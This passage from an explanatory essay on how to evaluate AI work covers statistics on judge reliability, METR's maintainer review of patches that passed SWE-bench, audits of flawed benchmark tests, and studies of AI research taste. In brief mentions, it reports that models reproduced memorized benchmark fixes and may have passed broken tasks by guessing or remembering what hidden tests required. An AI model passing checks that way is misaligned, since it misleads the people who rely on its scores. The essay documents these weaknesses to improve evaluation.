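A single lawyer's comparison was right about two-thirds of the time. The pooled ranking was much more accurate because it combined about 17 comparisons per task for each pair of quality levels.

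One explanation is that lawyers recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that they would struggle to list in a rubric. But the better versions also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues generated weaker versions that were longer than the better ones, had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have chosen the better version about 56% of the time, barely more often than the rubric did.

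That figure is rough, because length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a longer legal analysis may really be better. Still, it considerably weakens the case that the comparisons captured tacit expertise. Direct comparison also had its smallest advantage among the most senior lawyers, who should have had the most tacit knowledge, and this weakens the case further.

Evaluators can use more than one method. A rubric works well for facts that somebody can name in advance, and it shows developers what to fix. An overall verdict at least lets the judge object to something nobody anticipated, like the hundredfold dose. With little effort, evaluators could also ask the professional whether anything in the work would stop them from using it. Evaluators would then need to know whose objections to trust.

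### Checking judges without an answer key

Shanteau and another psychologist, David Weiss, proposed a test of expertise that needs no correct answers. A good judge should give different marks to work of different quality, and the same mark to the same work on another day. Their measure, the *Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio*, also bears the name of the statistician William Cochran, who had suggested a similar way of comparing measurement scales:

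ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average marks for different items, multiplied by the number of times the judge marked each one. Inconsistency is the variance of the judge's repeated marks for the same item, averaged across items. For example, both can be calculated for each of two physicians who give three answers a mark out of ten, then mark them again a month later.

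| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician A | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Physician B | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both physicians change their marks by two points between occasions. Physician A separates the answers more clearly, so A has the higher ratio. Someone who marked at random would get a ratio of around 1 over a large set of answers, so B's marks give no evidence of skill. A real test would need many more than three answers, and a long enough gap for the physicians to forget their first marks.

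The ratio measures expertise only if the quality a judge distinguishes consistently is the one the evaluator cares about. A physician who gave one point for every hundred words would give the same answer the same score every time, so her ratio would be infinite. A high ratio is therefore only weak evidence of expertise, though a low one is a good reason to doubt a judge. HealthBench has no repeated judgments, so the ratio can't be calculated for its physicians.

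In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene found a way to estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among several judges. The *Dawid–Skene model* is easiest to see in a simplified case. Three physicians mark a large set of answers as safe or unsafe. Half the answers are unsafe, and each physician is equally accurate on both kinds. Two physicians agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

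agreement = (accuracy 1 × accuracy 2) + (error rate 1 × error rate 2)

If physician A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, then A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The evaluator sees only these three agreement rates, but they give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. The only solution in which all three physicians beat chance is 90%, 80% and 70%.

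The evaluator can then weight their votes. Suppose A calls an answer unsafe while B and C call it safe. The odds that it is unsafe are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.96

A simple majority would pass the answer, but the weighted votes are almost evenly split, so a careful evaluator would ask for another opinion.

The full model drops the simplifications and estimates how common each class is and how often each judge confuses one class with another (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). A typical procedure starts with the majority verdicts, scores each judge against them, and uses those scores to reweight the votes. It then repeats the scoring and reweighting until the estimates stabilize.

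All of this assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose B and C both favor long answers, and are both wrong on 15% of answers instead of the 6% expected if their mistakes were independent. Each is as accurate as before, but they now agree 80% of the time. The same equations then give accuracies of 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C. A, the most accurate physician, now appears to be the least accurate, and with only three judges, nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

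Automated graders clearly violate the assumption. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* points to a likely reason, which is that such graders share training data and model families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine graders in a panel were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges whose errors correlate at r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

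k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that once errors can depend on each other in any way, the Dawid–Skene approach can no longer determine the judges' error rates.

Physicians differ from one another, but they share textbooks and guidelines, so their errors may overlap. The five expert readers of AI text made mistakes almost independently, but Russell and colleagues could tell only because they knew who had written each article.

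The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each answer has one correct verdict. Nagl describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners agreed fairly well where the grading rules were explicit, but much less well overall. One of the dissenting readings was legally defensible. The model would tend to count such a dissent as an error and give that examiner's future verdicts less weight.

Farrow and colleagues' planted errors can avoid some of these problems. An evaluator who takes a sound answer and changes one dose to a dangerous level knows that the altered version is worse, even without a general definition of a good answer. The two versions have the same author and almost the same length, so a judge gains nothing by recognizing a model's style or preferring long answers. When judges all miss the same planted error, they reveal the kind of shared mistake that the Dawid–Skene model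 can't detect. The evaluator should use only errors that experts agree are serious, and mix in unaltered answers.

Grading planted comparisons would take little time with HealthBench's short replies. In GDPval, 20 of them at 109 minutes each would take a professional about 36 hours. A benchmark with comparisons that long could include only a few per person, enough to estimate the panel's overall accuracy but not to rank its members.

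## Maintainers reviewing code that has passed its tests

Software projects often judge a proposed change twice, first by a formal metric and then by expert judgment. In an open-source project, a contributor submits the change, or *patch*, in a *pull request*. Automated tests check whether the program behaves correctly with the patch. A *maintainer*, one of the programmers who look after the project, then decides whether to merge it into the main code. AI coding benchmarks have mostly used only the tests.

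OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how one widely used benchmark works. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 Python projects. Each is a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that a programmer has already resolved. The model sees the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen:

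- tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix
- tests that passed on the old code and should still pass, to catch damage elsewhere

The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test.

Maintainers also consider whether a patch fits the project's conventions, design and architecture, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task that asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the new function and the other lines directly to the error stream, where the function also printed. The output was correct, but if someone later changes where the function prints, only the first line of such a warning will go to the new place. Under the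 maintainer's criteria, this was a reason to refuse the patch.

Ordinary merge decisions are a poor record of how maintainers judge code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 717 pull requests by AI agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, while 31.2% came from workflow constraints and 33.1% had no visible reason. A contributor's reputation can also affect the decision, so evaluators who want a judgment of the code alone have to ask maintainers for it.

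### A first comparison

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, first compared tests with human review in August 2025, partly to understand why AI tools had slowed experienced developers in its earlier trial. Its *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of the model's patches and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

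Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still got the core function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the maintainers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task.

Four patches are too few to support a firm conclusion. If half of the model's passing patches were fit to merge, all four would still be unfit about 6% of the time. The reviewers also did not maintain the projects and knew that a model had written the patches. They reviewed no human-written patches for comparison, which would have shown how strict they were.

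### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) corrected most of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and were included as a side check. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

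METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' usual automated checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also told them not to penalize a patch for lacking new tests, because nobody had properly asked the models to write any. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason, and estimated how far it had come toward being mergeable.

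The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR does not claim that this blinding was complete. AI code has recognizable patterns, and a maintainer might remember a human patch that was already in the project. METR also tested whether reviewing the same issue repeatedly made the maintainers harsher or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

METR grouped the reasons for rejection into three main types:

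- *Core functionality*: the patch does not resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the code is verbose, ignores the project's standards or has similar faults.

Anyone can check a claim of the first two types by writing a test that the patch fails, but a complaint about quality is harder to check. The reasons for rejection also showed progress that acceptance rates alone would have hidden. Claude Opus 4's patches were acceptable hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of them failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

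After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, their acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation between projects may be due to the reviewers.

METR also used the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Most of the benchmark's problems take people similar amounts of time, so these estimates are less stable than the gap in scores.

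The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker, and METR calls the trend only suggestive. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5, giving a 95% interval of about −1 to 20. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

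METR also does not take the gap as proof that models cannot write mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The study covers only part of one benchmark and one way of running the models. Maintainers' standards may also change as AI writes more code.

### Human patches as known-answer items

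To measure the maintainers' strictness, METR mixed in 47 *golden patches*, the original human solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (about 68%).

Most of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable. The maintainers rated the golden patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and in ordinary work a request for changes often leads to a merge after another round of review. Some of the rejections may have been right, since a project's standards can rise and an earlier reviewer may have been lenient. A past merge is therefore less reliable as a known answer than a record of who wrote a text.

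METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the golden patches' rate. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50

The test scores need no adjustment, because every golden patch passes the tests.

METR's error bars do not include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The gap also appears under a less strict standard. When METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

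### When maintainers accept bad patches

Dividing by 68% allows for good patches that maintainers reject, but assumes that they never accept a bad one. If they sometimes do, the acceptance rate is a mixture:

acceptance rate = h × (share good) + f × (1 − share good)

Here h is the share of good patches that maintainers accept and f is the share of bad patches that they accept. Solving for the share of good patches gives

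share good = (acceptance rate − f) / (h − f)

This is the standard correction for an imperfect test, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. It is also how a judge's 30% of flagged texts became an estimate of 21% AI texts in the opening section. METR's division is the special case in which f is zero. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, the same 34% becomes

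(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41

| Share of bad patches accepted | Estimated share of good patches |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |

METR's study provides only weak evidence of how often maintainers accept bad code. The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and on one of those issues the maintainers judged a failing patch to be valid. If the tests were right, the maintainers accepted bad work about 4% of the time. But one case in 27 is compatible with a rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose these patches at random. A bug that every test missed is probably also harder for a maintainer to spot.

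An evaluator could measure false acceptance directly by planting patches with known bugs, as Farrow and colleagues planted errors in medical answers. The bugs should be ones the benchmark's tests miss, since those are the cases where the maintainer's verdict adds information.

The correction also assumes that maintainers accept good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they dislike the way models write code and accept only half of the good AI patches, then a 34% acceptance rate means that 68% of the AI patches were good. The adjusted AI scores would also be too low if maintainers remembered some golden patches and accepted them for that reason, because the 68% acceptance rate for golden patches would then be too high a standard for unfamiliar code.

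Neither bias is likely to explain the whole gap. METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If all of those patches were good, maintainers rejected more than 60% of good AI work but only 32% of good human work. If they instead rejected good AI patches at the same 32% rate, and never accepted bad ones, an acceptance rate of 39% means that an estimated 57% of the AI patches were good. The estimate falls to 50% if they accepted a tenth of the bad ones.

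### Faults in the tests

The tests are sometimes wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. The audited problems were hard ones, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the roughly 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

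In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the issue did not mention, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not describe. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

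METR's side check, in which maintainers approved a failing patch on only one of 27 issues, does not necessarily contradict these findings. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad for other reasons. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the golden patches, so they probably rejected some valid patches that had failed the tests. The side check is therefore weaker support than it appears for METR's assumption that every failing patch deserved rejection. If that assumption is wrong, both the test scores and METR's estimates of mergeable work are too low.

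OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's original fixes or exact details of its problems, evidently from training data. Maintainer review does not solve this, since a maintainer would probably approve a memorized fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after an audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human supervision found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The engineers found some tests that were too strict and others that checked too little, so that incomplete fixes could pass. They marked the latter as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, more than twice the automated review's figure.

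The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If about 30% of its tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

Writing stronger tests helps only partly. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that 2,682 of 14,446 patches (18.6%) that had passed SWE-bench Verified failed SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests for the same problems. But when they looked more closely at 55 patches they classed as wrong, they found 32 cases where the stricter test may have checked for something the issue didn't require. A test writer who works from the official fix can easily mistake its details for requirements.

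Even if all 18.6% were wrong, hidden bugs would probably explain only part of the maintainers' rejections, though the two studies used different models and patches. Much of the rest would be due to the quality problems that maintainers named. Tests can also check for some of these problems. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a benchmark that turns maintainers' past review requests into separate tests, and reports that many patches with correct behavior fail them. Such tests can cover only objections that a maintainer has already put into words.

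### Results for newer models

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest substitutes are benchmarks in which software applies quality standards that people wrote or helped set.

FrontierCode, the source of the example about warnings, comes from Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and turned their standards into criteria. They marked a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

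The maintainers also had to test their own criteria. Each wrote a deliberately bad solution and tried to get it accepted, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. METR's golden patches could reveal only wrongful rejections.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced higher standards and larger tasks in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because the tasks and standards changed together, it is unclear how much the higher standards contributed to these drops.

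Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* allows a cleaner comparison because it scores the same solutions with and without quality checks. The checks cover whether a patch contains unnecessary code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and how its quality compares with that of an expert's patch.

| Model | Correct | Correct and passes quality checks | Share of correct solutions that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
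| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

The quality checks still lower the best models' scores by more than 20 points. But these models' correct solutions pass the checks more often than those of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, which supports METR's view that the gap is not a fixed limit on what models can do.

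In Senior SWE-Bench, two language models grade patches for taste, using thresholds that Snorkel AI calibrated against human reviewers. Snorkel AI does not report how often ordinary human patches would pass the same checks, so the benchmark's scores cannot be adjusted as METR's were. Grading a few dozen merged patches by other programmers would provide that rate, as long as each patch was compared with a different expert solution and not with itself.

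## Researchers judging ideas before the experiments are run

Researchers have more ideas than they can test, and a bad choice can waste months. *Research taste* is the ability to judge, before the results are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page describes it as an intuition that guides researchers toward productive lines of inquiry. Developers now want AI systems to choose research directions as well as pursue them, and the usual test of a model's ideas is to ask experienced researchers for their opinion.

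Someone reviewing a research proposal sees only a plan, whereas a maintainer can read a finished patch. The reviewer's verdict is partly a prediction, so an evaluator can check it by running the experiment and waiting for the result. This rarely happens, because experiments are expensive and the ideas reviewers reject are the least likely to be tried. A reviewer who turns down a good idea will probably never hear about the mistake, like the chick sexers who called every doubtful bird male. Reviewers therefore find it hard to get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs.

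### Carrying out 43 ideas

In a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, expert reviewers who did not know the source rated ideas from an AI agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, above ideas from human experts. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. In a later study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the researchers paid people to run the experiments.

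For the new study, 43 researchers chose topics they knew and were each given a random idea from one of those topics. Nineteen got an expert's idea and 24 got one from the AI. They had three months to carry out the project and write a short paper about the results, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and code, with four or five reviewers per project. The table gives average scores out of 10.

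| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost 1.9 points on effectiveness, while the human ideas lost 0.05. On all four measures, the AI ideas started significantly higher and fell significantly further.

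After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted once. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. Counting each idea once is safer, because reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or AI produce better ideas. The study therefore shows that the AI's apparent advantage disappeared, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

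Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas, and their code equally good. The researchers working on AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours against 113) but knew their topics slightly better. A third of the 66 people who signed up did not finish. This could have distorted the results if they had given up on bad ideas, but only one dropped out because of the idea.

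### Why more reviewers would not have helped

The reviewers overrated the AI's ideas on average, but got the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly right. Random errors would have mostly canceled out across 24 ideas, so this was a bias that a larger panel would not have removed. Nobody had picked the AI ideas for their high scores, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the drop either.

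In their comments before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, which may explain the bias. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". The ideas most likely to fail benefit most from this assumption. Human experts had probably discarded many such ideas before submitting one, and the AI agent may have been worse at filtering them out.

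The AI also proposed studies that were hard to carry out. Reviewers liked one of its ideas, about making a model play roles from different cultures, partly because native speakers would rate the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model to rate them instead, and a reviewer named this as a weakness. In all, researchers replaced planned human evaluations in six projects based on AI ideas and in none based on human ideas. Excluding those six projects did not change the main results, so overambitious plans explain only part of the drop. Reviewers who saw finished experiments also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs, which reviewers had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

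Scores before execution also poorly predicted which ideas from the same source would do well. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For excitement, it was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas, so the AI ideas that most excited reviewers beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterward.

These correlations are too imprecise to show that the reviewers had no skill. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with anything from about −0.25 to 0.54. Unreliable scores also make correlations look weaker than they are:

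observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. More reviewers per idea would reduce this gap.

A panel's blinded comparison of AI and human proposals is therefore weak evidence of which would produce better research. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reports a draw between proposals from a specially trained model and proposals derived from published papers, with 25 wins, 10 ties and 25 losses. The three annotators were unanimous in only 5% to 12% of cases, and nobody ran the experiments. If the annotators overrated AI proposals as much as Si's reviewers did, the model's proposals would do clearly worse than the paper-derived ones when carried out.

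Blinding still prevents open prejudice, so evaluators should keep it, but they should record each proposal's source and correct for it afterwards. To work out the correction, they would need to run the experiments for a sample of proposals from each source, much as METR used human patches to measure its maintainers' strictness. They could then subtract the average drop in score after the experiments from each new AI proposal's score. The correction would apply only to the model whose proposals were tested, and it would not help evaluators choose among that model's ideas, because it lowers all their scores equally.

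### Ten researchers, one author

Comparing proposals by a single author avoids bias toward one source. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test whether a verdict would hold up, Baig and colleagues compared it with the verdicts of two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion.

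Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% for verdicts that a researcher gave with strong confidence after discussion. Neither strong confidence nor discussion raised agreement much alone, with 59% agreement for strongly confident verdicts before discussion and 49% across all verdicts after it. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and was the best of several combinations, so luck may account for some of the improvement.

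The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. On these clearer cases, other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been instructed not to. These figures measure only agreement, since nobody carried out the proposals.

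### Citations

Researchers can also judge ideas by waiting to see which papers others cite, which takes fewer resources than running experiments. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. They trained automated graders to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

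One grader was right on 83.1% of pairs of papers published in 2025, after its training data ended, compared with 71.7% for the same model before training. An answer counted as correct only if the grader chose the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. Training also improved accuracy when both papers were linked to the same professor or covered very similar topics, so the grader had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

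This test is large and inexpensive, but it doesn't quite measure how well ideas can be judged in advance. Researchers usually write an abstract after the experiments, and often mention the results in it. Ideas that failed and never became papers are missing. Citations also partly measure attention, and the same grader was 86.3% accurate at predicting which papers would get more attention online. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. Counting citations for 2025 papers in 2026 will miss most of those.

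They also used a grader to train a model to propose ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, but language models made the comparisons and nobody tested the ideas. Given what happened to the ideas in Si's study, this is weak evidence that they would work.

### Computing time saved

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure taste by how little computing time a researcher needs to solve a problem. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code. Each attempt can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. The score is

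compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same result. If an expert finishes with a result after 40 hours and a model gets there in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The 24 human experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

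Expert opinion doesn't affect the score, so a persuasive proposal gets no credit unless it works. But the benchmark supplies the problem and a quick, accurate measure of progress. To see how much the measure mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's also fell by more than half. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts didn't try the tasks with the measure hidden, so they might have slowed down just as much.

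The models mostly won by tuning and combining known methods. An automated grader examined 540 of their final submissions and found none with a truly new component. None of the human submissions had one either. The strongest experts were better at judging which results might be due to chance. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

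### Running every proposal

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, the model named in advance a result that would count as a success, estimated the chance of getting it and ranked the experiment against its other four. AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

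The forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The models scored 0.192, while predicting from the success rate on the other papers scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five planned experiments, did about as well, so the proposing model's extra reading and literature searches had not measurably improved its forecasts.

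The rankings were less impressive. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written down first would have worked almost as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15).

Meeting the registered success criterion is also a poor measure of an experiment's worth. Four of the proposed experiments tested the same hypothesis and produced evidence for it. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tended to set stricter criteria, so their experiments succeeded about half as often as those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

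In *rTaste*, three language models judged which experiments were valuable. Two of them, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had also carried out the experiments and were among the models being tested. All three knew the results when they gave their ratings, and they tended to favor successful experiments. No human researcher rated or ranked the proposals, so the paper cannot show whether the models' taste is better or worse than a person's. The forecasts had a firmer standard, because rerunning the code settled whether each result had occurred.

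### Experts look at newer proposals

For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals in four areas of AI research. Eleven experienced human reviewers then assessed 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers from 2026, without being told which was which. The scores below are out of 100.

| | Human papers | AI proposals | Difference |
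| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 9 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 12 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 11 |

The AI proposals were nearly as well presented as the papers, but reviewers thought them much less likely to work. In the first round of Si's study, by contrast, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective.

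Reviewers may have become warier of AI since then. They labeled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-written, a d′ of about 1.4, so the blinding hid the source only partly. The human side was also stronger, because a published paper usually comes from an idea that held up in experiments, whereas Si's experts had submitted untested ideas. The six models were mostly small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. A fairer test would compare proposals from the strongest models with human proposals written before any experiments, including those the researchers later abandoned.

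Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely more than 90,000 AI proposals matched the research people later published in 2026. For cited literature, the AI proposals matched the human papers about 26% as closely as the human papers matched one another, and for ideas, 18% as closely. The proposals shared problems with the human papers far more often than they shared methods.

The reviewers rated AI proposals with no human counterpart especially unlikely to succeed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than opportunities people had missed. But nobody tried them, and an opportunity that a whole field has missed would probably look unpromising to reviewers from that field. Matching human work doesn't guarantee quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received the lowest ratings.

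### Designing experiments and choosing questions

AI now designs experiments better than experts do when it is given the problem and a clear measure of success. It appears to be weaker at choosing the problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

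Models also draw on a narrower range of ideas than researchers do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind each of thousands of published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect existing lines of work, compared with 12% of those in the published papers. In Kanke's study, only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, while 66% built on the paper the model had read.

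Models cannot yet replace expert reviewers of proposals either. In *TASTE*, Fable 5 reached 60%, well short of the researchers' 77%. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and Kanke summarizes the result as a strong bias toward approval.

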